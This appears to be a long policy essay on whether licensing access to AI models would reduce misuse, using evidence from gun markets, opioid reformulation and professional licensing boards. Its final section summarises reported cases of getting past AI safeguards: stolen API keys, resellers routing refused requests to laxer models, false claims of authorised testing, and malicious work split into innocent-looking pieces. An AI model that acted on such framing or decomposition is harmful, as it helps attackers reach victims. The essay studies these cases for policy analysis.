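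The measure also leaves out guns from other states, and strict rules at home may encourage criminals to buy guns there. Laqueur and colleagues report that 15 per cent of the crime guns ATF traced in California in 2010 had first been sold in another state, rising to 29 per cent in 2021. Purchase limits may do more to reduce trafficking between states than within them. The Duke Sanford School of Public Policy describes a study of handguns recovered in Boston over three decades, which found that fewer came illegally from states with a one-gun-a-month rule.

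### Where inmates got their guns

In autumn 2013 Philip Cook, Susan Parker and Harold Pollack arranged interviews with inmates of the Cook County Jail in Chicago. Cook (2015) explains in *Observations on Underground Gun Markets* that the sheriff selected men awaiting trial who had been involved with guns and gangs, and a professional interviewer promised them anonymity. The Chicago Maroon reported that only two of the 99 men had bought a gun at a gun store. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small.

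Larger surveys found much the same. *Key Findings* (Cook, Pollack and White, 2019) describes interviews with 221 Chicago residents in Illinois prisons, who had got 30 per cent of their guns from friends and 13 per cent from acquaintances. In a 2016 national survey of prisoners, cited by Laqueur and colleagues, 43 per cent of those who had a gun during their offence had got it on the illicit market, and another 25 per cent from family or friends or as a gift. Only 7 per cent had bought it from a licensed dealer in their own name, and 6 per cent had stolen it.

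Background checks are one reason criminals avoid shops, so the fact that criminals don't use shops doesn't show that the checks are pointless. Surveys of people who had a gun show which substitutes successful criminals used, but they leave out anyone who tried to get a gun and failed. We therefore can't use them to estimate how many people found no substitute, which is the quantity (*n*) that premise 3 is about.

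The underground market also has drawbacks for its customers. A buyer usually needs to know someone who can supply a gun and will trust him. To avoid arrest, 60 per cent of the Illinois prisoners had sometimes chosen not to carry a gun, 45 per cent had discarded guns and 36 per cent had sold them. The jail interviews suggested that offenders typically used a gun in a crime within weeks or months of getting it. People who get rid of guns this often must keep finding new ones, so interrupting the supply could have a quick effect.

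### Straw purchases and private sales

Nearly every gun on the underground market began in a licensed dealer's stock. An older ATF report found that only about 12 per cent of traced crime guns were still with the person who had bought them from a licensed dealer. According to Everytown (2026), which draws on ATF's trafficking investigations, straw purchases and unlicensed dealing account for more than half of trafficked guns.

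A straw purchase defeats the background check because the person buying the gun for someone else has a clean record. The dealer may notice warning signs, such as the buyer's boyfriend choosing the gun and supplying the cash, and can refuse the sale. But a dealer who ignores such signs makes more money, so oversight could reduce diversion even though dealers can't be certain of a buyer's intent.

Private sales avoid the check altogether. Federal law lets people sell guns from a personal collection, or make occasional sales as a hobby, without a licence. These sellers may not knowingly supply someone whom the law bars from owning a gun, but they don't have to run a check or keep records. In 2019 a gunman killed seven people in Midland and Odessa, Texas. Federal law barred him from owning a gun, but after failing a dealer's background check some years before the shooting, he bought one from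 an unlicensed dealer.

In 2022, after that shooting, Congress passed a law that tried to clarify who needs a licence. The test still depends on intent, as ATF's *Revising Regulations Defining “Engaged in the Business” as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026) explains. Someone who buys ten identical handguns and resells them for profit at a flea market three days later is a dealer, but someone who sells off a personal collection of 50 may not be. In 2024 ATF added a rule that presumed certain people to be dealers, including those who repeatedly resold guns within 30 days of buying them. ATF hoped that more sellers would get licences and run checks.

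The number of licensed dealers instead fell from 47,776 in the 2024 financial year to 46,072 in 2025, and in May 2026 ATF proposed repealing the presumptions. This is weak evidence that private sellers can't be brought into a licensing system, because the number had been falling since at least 2021 and ATF found no civil case in which its staff had relied on the presumptions. Within weeks of the rule taking effect, a federal court in Texas also barred ATF from enforcing it against four states and several other plaintiffs. Everytown (2026) objected to the proposal and asked ATF to estimate its effect on public safety. Dealing without a licence remains a crime, according to ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*.

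Some states require background checks for private sales as well. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*, a recent evaluation of five of these states, warns that such rules are hard to enforce, especially without a permit system, and that nobody knows how many offenders they would keep from getting a gun.

### Home-made guns

Federal law generally doesn't require Americans to put serial numbers on guns they make for their own use. For years, companies sold kits with an unfinished frame (the part that holds the firing mechanism) and often the tools to complete it. ATF did not count many of these frames as firearms, so the companies could sell them without a background check. People call guns made this way "ghost guns" because the police can't trace them.

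Home-made guns are still a small share of crime guns nationally. Police recovered 92,702 of them and submitted them for tracing between 2017 and 2023, about 4 per cent of all traced crime guns, according to ATF figures from January 2025 that Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence* quotes. The share grew much faster in California, where home-made guns began to appear among crime guns in 2015 or 2016 and made up about 20 per cent by 2021. In some of the California cases, the only offence was having an unregistered gun, but home-made guns still made up 13 per cent of the guns recovered in violent crimes.

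Laqueur and colleagues note that home-made guns spread earlier and further in states with strict gun laws, probably because people who could not buy guns legally wanted another source. California shows how a new technology can weaken a licensing system that had worked better before. In San Francisco, which has no legal gun sales, close to 30 per cent of recovered crime guns were home-made. San Diego's share was similar, so strict local rules can't be the whole explanation.

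ATF responded in 2022 with a rule that treated kits as firearms if a buyer could readily turn them into working guns. Manufacturers and others sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Court reasoned that the law already covered starter guns that someone could readily convert to fire bullets, and that some kits took no more time or effort to finish. But the Court rejected only the claim that the rule was invalid in every case, so the maker of a less complete kit could still argue that the law does not cover that kit. In May 2026 ATF was still reviewing the rule.

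The ruling lets the government extend the dealer's licensing requirement to kits sold as a substitute, because a kit has a seller whom officials can find and regulate. It is harder to extend the requirement to a design file that someone downloads and prints at home.

### OxyContin and heroin

Doctors and pharmacies are the licensed channel for strong painkillers. By 2010, large amounts of one such drug, OxyContin, were reaching people outside it. The pill released the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, but people who crushed it could take the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped supplying pharmacies with the original pill and offered only a version that was hard to crush. Misuse fell by about 40 per cent.

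The 2010 reformulation of OxyContin changed a product rather than a licence, but it is a useful test because it closed one source across the country almost at once. Alpert and colleagues compared states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had. Heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in both groups until 2010, then rose much faster in the states with more misuse. Each percentage-point drop in misuse caused by the new pill led to an estimated 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The change could explain up to 80 per cent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013, and total overdose deaths did not fall.

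Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) reached the same conclusion by a different method in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. Heroin deaths began climbing the month after the reformulation, and they rose more where heroin had been easier to get. A heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented.

Most people did not switch to heroin. In a small survey that Alpert and colleagues cite, 33 per cent of 153 OxyContin users had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those had chosen heroin, which is less than a quarter of the whole group. This minority could cancel out the benefit, presumably because heroin is so much more likely to kill.

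Heroin use had begun to rise before 2010, so some researchers doubt that the new pill was the main cause. But the earlier rise does not explain why the trend changed so sharply that year, or why it changed most in states where OxyContin misuse had been common. States were also setting up databases to monitor prescriptions at the time, and Florida was closing "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioids freely. Alpert and colleagues' estimates held up when they accounted for the databases and left out Florida. Other research has found some evidence that the databases themselves pushed people towards illegal drugs.

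Alpert hoped that the new pill might still lead fewer people to start misusing opioids, according to the American Economic Association. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found no such benefit in data up to 2017. Instead, total overdose deaths had risen most in the states most exposed to the change. A state with moderately higher exposure (one standard deviation) had about 4.7 more deaths per 100,000 people in 2017 than it otherwise would have. The new heroin users had enlarged the illegal market, and its suppliers began mixing in fentanyl, which is cheaper and far more potent.

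Opioid users are an extreme case, because dependence makes them unusually determined. But the research shows that closing a channel can move people to something more harmful and help a new industry grow.

### Wiring without an electrician

Homeowners who can't find or afford a licensed electrician can do the wiring themselves, hire an unlicensed handyman, or put the job off. Many American states allow homeowners to wire their own houses, usually with a permit and an inspection. Nobody has good figures on illegal handyman work, because neither the customer nor the handyman has reason to report it. Carroll and Gaston's electrocution figures don't measure it either.

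How often people turn to unlicensed alternatives probably depends on the job. Anyone with a screwdriver and an online video can replace a light switch, and no inspector will see it. Few people would try to wire an office block without a licence, because the work is difficult and the owner needs an inspector's approval before tenants move in. Licensing is therefore most effective where the job is too hard for amateurs and somebody checks the result. A cyberattack might be as hard as wiring an office block, but nobody inspects it before it happens.

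### Casual and determined offenders

The gun and opioid evidence suggests that licensing can prevent some harm even when many people get around it. Suppose a licensing body refuses 100 people who mean harm. Most are casual offenders who would each do one unit of harm, and a few are determined offenders who would each do ten.

| | Casual | Determined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People refused | 80 | 20 | 100 |
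| Harm they would have done | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| Find a substitute | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Give up | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Harm prevented | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The refusals stop 62 per cent of the people but only 29 per cent of the harm, so *n* is 0.29 when weighted by harm. That reduction is still worth having. Missouri's handgun permits seem to have achieved something similar. They probably prevented a substantial share of gun homicides, even though the state's criminals could still get guns from friends, thieves and other illegal sources.

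The table assumes that a substitute is exactly as harmful as the original. If the substitute instead made everyone who switched half as dangerous, the refusals would prevent another 100 units of harm. But a substitute can also be more harmful, as with heroin. If it made the 38 people who switched 50% more dangerous, they would do 100 extra units of harm, more than the 80 that the refusals prevented.

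### What would have to hold for software

A straw purchaser who wants to supply ten criminals has to obtain ten guns, and each purchase adds to the risk that somebody will notice. But one leaked copy of a piece of software can supply everyone, so stopping nine out of ten thefts of a model's parameters achieves almost nothing if the tenth thief publishes them.

Access to a model on a company's own computers is more like access to guns, and in one respect is easier to control. A licence holder can share a login with several criminals, but the company may notice the extra activity and can close the account, whereas a dealer can't disable a gun after selling it. The evidence from guns therefore applies best while only models that companies run themselves have the dangerous capability.

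Once an adequate model is available to download, premise 3 can hold only if using it still involves some expense, trouble or risk. In the earlier example, the illegal gun had a full cost of $700, so only people who valued a gun at more than $875 would bother with it. If a free model is 80 per cent as useful as a licensed one, and the trouble and risk of using it amount to only $20, anyone who values the licensed model at more than $25 will switch. That would include nearly all the casual offenders who gave up in the gun example.

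Several obstacles could make misuse harder with a free model. The model might be much worse at the task, such as writing a working exploit for a well-defended system. It might need expensive hardware, or skills that a casual offender lacks. Renting the hardware might leave records he would rather not leave. But suppliers can remove these obstacles, much as the illegal drug trade adapted to its new customers. One skilled criminal could set up a copied model on a server and sell access to people who couldn't run it themselves.

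Someone who has downloaded a model can also use it indefinitely, whereas Chicago's criminals had to keep replacing their guns, which gave the police repeated chances to interrupt the supply. The downloaded model will fall behind the newest licensed ones, but that protects victims only if their defences improve. Its user may also be harder to catch than he was as a customer, because no AI company sees what he asks the model to do.

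## Who controls the licence

The people who issue licences may care about things other than public safety. In most American professions, they are members of the profession and can charge more when fewer people join. Premise 4 requires the licensing body to act for the public, and there is plenty of evidence from the professions on how often licensing bodies do so.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve an industry more than the public. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that people usually trace the idea to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, although he never used the phrase in it. Stigler argued that industries usually seek out their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

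His explanation begins with what an industry would want from a government. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share of it, whereas a limit on newcomers keeps the gain for existing firms. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. An industry can also use rules against a rival industry. In the early 1930s, when American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

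Voters tolerate such rules because each loses so little. Suppose a licensing rule adds $500 to the price of a penetration test, and 200 firms each do 20 tests a year for different clients. Each of the 4,000 clients loses $500, which is too little to justify hiring a lobbyist. Each firm gains $10,000 a year, and together they gain $2 million, so they have good reason to defend the rule.

Stigler's explanation is more convincing than his claim that capture is the normal case, which an article on ProMarket calls an overstatement. He tested part of his theory by checking whether American states licensed an occupation earlier where it was larger or more concentrated in cities. Fewer than half of his estimates were statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". Capture also does not always favour the biggest firms. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959,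 the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, while the largest got 3.8 per cent. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

A bad rule can also arise without capture. Suppose a licensing board requires every penetration-testing firm to carry $5 million of insurance. The board may have overestimated the damage a careless tester can do. Or it may have asked established firms how much insurance they carry, because nobody else knew, and received an honest answer that happened to suit large firms. It is capture if the board keeps the figure because it shuts small firms out. Capture and honest mistakes are hard to tell apart at first, but a board that made an honest mistake should correct it when someone shows that the figure is too high. Its mistakes should also hurt established firms about as often as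 they help them.

### Dentists and teeth whitening

The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners shows how a licensing body can use its powers against competitors. The board consisted of six dentists, one dental hygienist and one consumer, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's case summary, *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners*. The state's dentists elected the six dentists.

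Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 spas and salons were offering the same service for less, and dentists complained to the state's Board of Dental Examiners, as ABMP's *NC Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* recounts. Most of the complaints were about low prices and few mentioned possible harm to customers, according to the Supreme Court's opinion. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during the dispute had earned substantial fees from whitening.

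The board sent 47 official letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, although state law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry. It also warned shopping-mall operators about renting space to non-dentists who offered the service. The salons stopped offering whitening. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found that the board had illegally suppressed competition. The FTC rejected the board's safety argument because the evidence suggested that non-dentists could whiten teeth safely.

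The board replied that it was a state agency, and competition law generally exempts states. On 25 February 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. Mintz's *No Active State Supervision, No Antitrust Immunity* (2015) explains that a board made up of people who compete in the market it regulates gets the exemption only if the state actively supervises it. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that an industry can capture a regulator in many ways, and that courts would struggle to tell when it had happened. He was right that the ruling covers only one kind of capture, because it does not apply to officials who hope for a job in the industry but do not yet compete in it.

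The Court did not bar practitioners from serving on boards, and a board with no dentists might have trouble recognising bad dentistry. The ruling would also apply to a state board of penetration testers if it sent similar letters to newcomers.

### Strict at entry, lenient afterwards

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, attended licensing board meetings in Tennessee for several years and concludes in *The Licensing Racket* (2025) that boards are strict about who enters a profession but lax in disciplining its members. The dental board's membership was also typical. In an earlier study of about 1,800 state boards, Allensworth found that the law required 85 per cent of them to draw a majority of their members from the profession they licensed.

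Medical boards have the most detailed disciplinary records. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted the serious actions they took between 2017 and 2019, such as revoking or restricting a doctor's licence. Kentucky had the highest rate, at about 2.3 a year for every 1,000 doctors, while the District of Columbia's was about 0.3. Differences in how hard the boards try seem a better explanation than differences in the quality of doctors, which is unlikely to vary that much across the country.

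A 2011 study by the same group found that hospitals and similar bodies had disciplined 10,672 doctors by restricting or removing their right to practise there. State boards had taken no action against 5,887 of them, or 55 per cent. Some of those cases may not have justified action against a licence. But other doctors at the hospital usually make these decisions, so in many cases the board had done nothing even though colleagues who knew the doctor's work had judged it a problem.

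Sympathy for colleagues is only part of the reason licensing boards find it harder to expel a member than to refuse an applicant. A board can refuse an applicant who lacks a document. To remove a member, even an honest board usually has to investigate, hold a hearing and prove its case against the member's lawyer, because the law protects people from losing their livelihood unfairly. Some boards also have few investigators.

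For misuse, weak discipline is probably the more dangerous of the two failures. Peter Williams was a senior manager at Trenchant, a company that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of these tools and selling them to a Russian broker. He would have passed any test of competence and most background checks, so only someone watching what he did after he was hired could have caught him.

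A high refusal rate is poor evidence that a licensing board is protecting anyone. In an invented example, a board has 1,000 members, ten of whom are selling access to criminals, and receives 1,000 new applications, two of them from people who would do the same. The board introduces a difficult examination that fails 300 applicants but whose results are unrelated to honesty. On average, the examination keeps out 0.6 dangerous applicants and about 299 harmless ones. Catching half of the dishonest members instead would stop five. The people the board wrongly refuses also include testers who would have found flaws before criminals did.

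### The charge against AI companies

When the head of OpenAI asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, critics suspected that he wanted protection from competitors. Guha and colleagues call licensing "particularly susceptible to capture". They cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health occupations. Established companies can bear the costs of a licence more easily than small ones, and strict requirements can amount to a partial ban. They also worry that fewer people would be in a position to object, since licensing might put the most advanced AI out of most people's reach.

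When GPT-4 was the leading model, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the lobbying for licences could itself be seen as regulatory capture. They argued that if the lobbying succeeded, companies could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders instead of answering them. They also expected a few dominant models to create a security problem, because one flaw would affect thousands of applications at once.

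A rule can be justified even if a company profits from it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it far more easily than small ones, but few people would want to abolish the tests. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose work the article describes, thinks Stigler's insights still matter but takes a less absolute view of them.

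OpenAI's proposals are consistent with both a wish to prevent harm and a wish to hold back competitors. In May 2023 the company said that models below a significant capability threshold, including open-source ones, should not need licences. At the time, such a threshold would have burdened OpenAI before almost anyone else, which counts against the simplest version of the second interpretation. But smaller developers would reach a fixed threshold later, when the leaders already had compliance departments and the newcomers still had to build theirs. An observer can't settle which motive was stronger. It is more useful to check whether each requirement prevents harm that a cheaper one would not.

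These critics were mainly discussing developer licences. An operator licence gives AI companies mixed incentives, because every refused applicant is a lost customer. Established security firms would benefit more obviously, because they would face fewer new competitors. AI companies could still gain if the licence also covered open-weight models. The developer of a downloadable model cannot check who runs it, so the rule could push its law-abiding users to closed models.

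### A framework that few people have read

The White House framework for reviewing frontier models has drawn the same charge. In August 2026, officials went over it with a selected group of companies that included Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that a month later only a few people had seen the document, and officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

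An innocent explanation for this is that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities, so a company that has none would have nothing to submit. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out for this kind of reason. Open-source developers also had an ally present, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models.

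It is unclear whether exclusion hurts open-source developers. They avoid a review of up to 30 days, which could help them catch up. But they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and Nolan found that some don't know whether they could submit a model. Because the rules are secret, they can't tell which effect will be larger or propose a change.

Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked the president on 9 September 2026 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework for security or confidentiality, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest AI companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench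 those companies' models. They also pointed out that Congress could not easily write its own rules without seeing the government's.

Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

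The choice of trusted partners, the organisations that get covered models before general release, is even harder to follow. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The June executive order gives developers a say in the choice, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that a source told CNBC the White House would approve companies through Gold Eagle, a new government clearing house for software flaws.

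The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for a civilian standards agency to publish the missing criteria for trusted partners. It also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. To address this, it proposes that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments.

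Secrecy doesn't prove that anyone has captured the process. Officials may have good reasons to hide how they test a model's hacking abilities, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test. That reason hardly applies to the criteria for choosing partners. If those criteria are secret, a rural hospital doesn't know what to improve before it applies, whereas a large company can send a lobbyist to ask. Over time, the list would probably favour organisations with good connections, even if every official were honest.

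### Company, government agency or professional board

An AI company, a government agency and a board of practitioners would each make different mistakes in licensing operators.

| Licensing body | Reason to admit | Reason to refuse | What a refused applicant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | More customers | Blame for an attack, and the cost of vetting | Reapply, or try another company |
| Government agency | Pressure from applicants and politicians | Blame for an attack | Usually ask for reasons and go to court |
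| Professional board | More fees, and sympathy for colleagues | Less competition for members | Usually get a hearing and go to court, if it is a state board |

An AI company has financial reasons both to approve and to refuse applicants. Suppose a review costs $1,000 in staff time. A bank that will spend $1 million on the model is worth several reviews, but a three-person firm that will spend $2,000 may not be worth a second one. The company may therefore treat small firms worse even if it has nothing against them. If it also sells its own security tools, it will be judging applications from competitors. Its great advantage is that it can see how customers use the model and can suspend an account within minutes. But Anthropic's published cybersecurity rules include no appeal, and a contract that lets the company withdraw access at its sole discretion gives a customer little basis for a challenge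 in court.

A government agency loses no sales by refusing a licence, so it may be too cautious. If a licence holder attacks a power station, reporters will ask who approved him. But if the agency refuses an honest tester, nobody will connect that refusal to a later break-in through a flaw she would have found. A new government may also want to reward its friends with licences.

American law gives applicants some protection against an agency. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines administrative law and constitutional rights as limits on licensing AI models, and similar limits would apply to licensing users. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that refuses an application must generally give its reasons. Before withdrawing a licence, it must usually give the holder a written warning and a chance to correct the problem, except in urgent or wilful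 cases. But Congress exempted export controls from most of that act. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls, which are among the powers that give companies the least opportunity to object.

A professional board understands the work best. Penetration testers would know which certificates show real skill, and they might recognise a false reference sooner than a civil servant would. But they would be choosing their own competitors and disciplining their own colleagues, as dentists and doctors do.

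The evidence from the professions suggests dividing control of the licence. Practitioners could design the technical test, an agency could publish the criteria and hear appeals, and AI companies could watch for misuse and suspend accounts. No single group would then control both entry and discipline. Premise 4 probably holds well enough for such a system to prevent some misuse, but not well enough to trust any one of the three bodies alone. However, each body can blame the others when something goes wrong.

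### Safeguards with a record

Stigler thought it pointless to preach to regulators, since they respond to whoever supports and rewards them. Safeguards that change what officials can do, or what others can find out, should work better than appeals to conscience.

Published criteria make it harder for officials to sell favours. New York City's police used to have wide discretion over who could carry a handgun, because applicants had to show "proper cause". In 2016 Alex Lichtenstein, who helped people apply, pleaded guilty to bribing officers in the police licensing division. He had boasted of obtaining about 150 licences. An applicant who plainly meets published criteria has less reason to pay a middleman, and an auditor can spot a licence that went to someone who doesn't meet them. Published criteria also help criminals prepare convincing applications, so an agency might publish which documents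 it accepts but not how it detects forged ones.

Refused applicants need reasons and an appeal, because even a well-meaning agency makes clerical errors. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list. The government would not tell her why. The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath, and a judge ordered a correction the next year. If the government had told her the reason, it might have found the error within weeks. American citizens and permanent residents can now ask for confirmation that they are on the list, and they sometimes get an unclassified summary of the reasons. Similar summaries could help firms that fail Anthropic's joint review with the government, because the review may rely on intelligence that officials won't disclose.

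Outside members can object when a board protects its own profession, but one is not enough, as the lone consumer on the dental board found. Britain's General Medical Council has six doctors and six lay members, and a separate tribunal decides the most serious cases. There is little good evidence on how much lay members change decisions. A board for AI operators could reserve seats for hospitals and banks, which would suffer break-ins if the board were too lax and a shortage of good testers if it were too strict.

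Expiry dates can apply to a licence or to the whole system. If a licence lapses after a year, its holder must prove again that the firm exists and controls its accounts. An expiry date for the system forces lawmakers to decide whether to renew it, and they usually do. Many American states have reviewed their licensing boards this way since the 1970s, but Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Licence holders turn up to defend the system, but the people it excluded rarely come to oppose it. A restriction on an AI model should therefore end automatically after a few months unless officials publish a reason to renew it, such as evidence that no downloadable model can yet do the same work.

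## How people who misused AI got their access

Even an honest and competent licensing body cannot prevent misuse that falls outside its licences. Premise 5 is that a material share of misuse happens through access the licence would cover. AI companies now publish reports on people they have banned, and some of these reports explain how those people got access to a model.

Whether a licence would have covered a case depends on the licence's scope. The narrowest version would apply only to the strongest models, such as Anthropic's Mythos. A licence for particular kinds of work, like the existing trusted access programmes, would apply to anyone who wanted help with exploits, whichever model they used. A general licence would apply to every use of a capable model that a company runs on its own computers. A criminal who writes malware with an ordinary Claude subscription would need a licence under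 the second and third versions but not the first.

### Five routes to a model

| Route | Effect of a licence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account in a true name | Blocks some offenders | The check may catch a bad record or a suspicious purpose. Anyone it misses is easier to trace |
| An account under a false or stolen identity | Slows them | Invented customers become harder to create, but a key stolen from a licence holder still works |
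| A reseller or shared account | Slows them | The reseller needs licensed accounts, but one account can serve many people |
| An insider at an approved organisation | Leaves most of them untouched | The organisation has already passed the check |
| A model outside any provider's control | Leaves them untouched | Nobody has to give permission |

Offenders often combine these routes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took API keys from companies they had broken into, and one of them used a stolen key to run further attacks for about three weeks.

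Some people don't know which model they are using. The Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, used what seemed to be Moonshot's own model to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. A licensing check on Claude would not have reached this customer, because Moonshot held the accounts.

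### The 832 banned accounts

The most useful figures come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of the accounts and human investigators found others. The study leaves out banned accounts that had too little detail to classify, so its sample is not random.

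For each account, the researchers matched a summary of its activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Most of the activity was preparation. Malware was the most common product, and 560 accounts (67 per cent) used Claude to write it. About 65 per cent wanted help disguising files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

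The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the harm that resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second.

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of this rise. The score also doesn't measure damage, since someone who builds working malware and never uses it can still score highly. But the kind of help people asked for changed too. Requests connected with finding user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 per cent, while those connected with phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. This fits a real shift towards using AI during a break-in as well as before it.

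Skill made little difference to how many techniques people used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A competence test may therefore reduce misuse more than it first appears. It can exclude unskilled criminals who depend on AI to attempt an expert's attack and have no certificate or past client to show, though some of them would then look for a stolen login.

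The study does not say how many of the 832 accounts were in true names, or how many belonged to resellers. It reports only which product people used, and 80 per cent misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. So the accounts can't be sorted by route, but they can be sorted roughly by the scope of the licence:

- A licence for the Mythos models alone would have covered none of them, because Anthropic released the first of those models in April 2026, after the study period.
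- A licence for kinds of work would have covered at least the 560 that wrote malware, provided the safeguards recognised what they were asking for.
- A general licence would have covered them all.

A 2025 case shows how licensing particular kinds of work could hinder misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. The criminal's standing instructions to Claude falsely claimed that the work was network testing under official contracts. Anyone can type such a claim, but applicants for Anthropic's Red Team tier must now support it with documents.

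However, the condition about recognising requests can be hard to meet. An Iranian user with free accounts under 16 one-person organisations developed spying tools aimed at people in Iran. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less well when the user split the job into pieces that looked like ordinary web development. Licensing by kind of work would not have caught those pieces.

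### A hacktivist, a reseller and a consultant

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involve hacking, fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons. The company chose the most notable and novel ones, so they can show how offenders get access but not how common each route is.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The hacktivist kept a list of 42 targets and broke into at least 14. One break-in produced about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. They then built a dark web site where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

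The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys that their owners had left exposed online. The hacktivist had software that found such keys and switched between them, which mixed the attacks in with the owners' normal traffic. Licensing would have required background checks on the owners but not on the hacktivist. Some of the security conditions that come with a licence would have helped more. If every key had expired after a week, as Anthropic requires of organisations with Defense Access, the hacktivist would have had to keep finding new ones. That would have slowed the campaign, though perhaps not by much, because the software searched for keys automatically.

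The reseller case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and lasting pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that made its traffic appear to come from the United States and served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

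Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

This may not have been misuse. Similar research can help people develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not say that the scientists meant harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone planned to make a weapon. The company was worried mainly because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

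A licence would have made it harder for the operator to return, since each new identity would have needed its own approval. But the platform's customers were working scientists. If they had applied directly, a licensing body that checked their qualifications would have found them genuine, and could have refused them only because of their country or employer. That would be a crude test, because when Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

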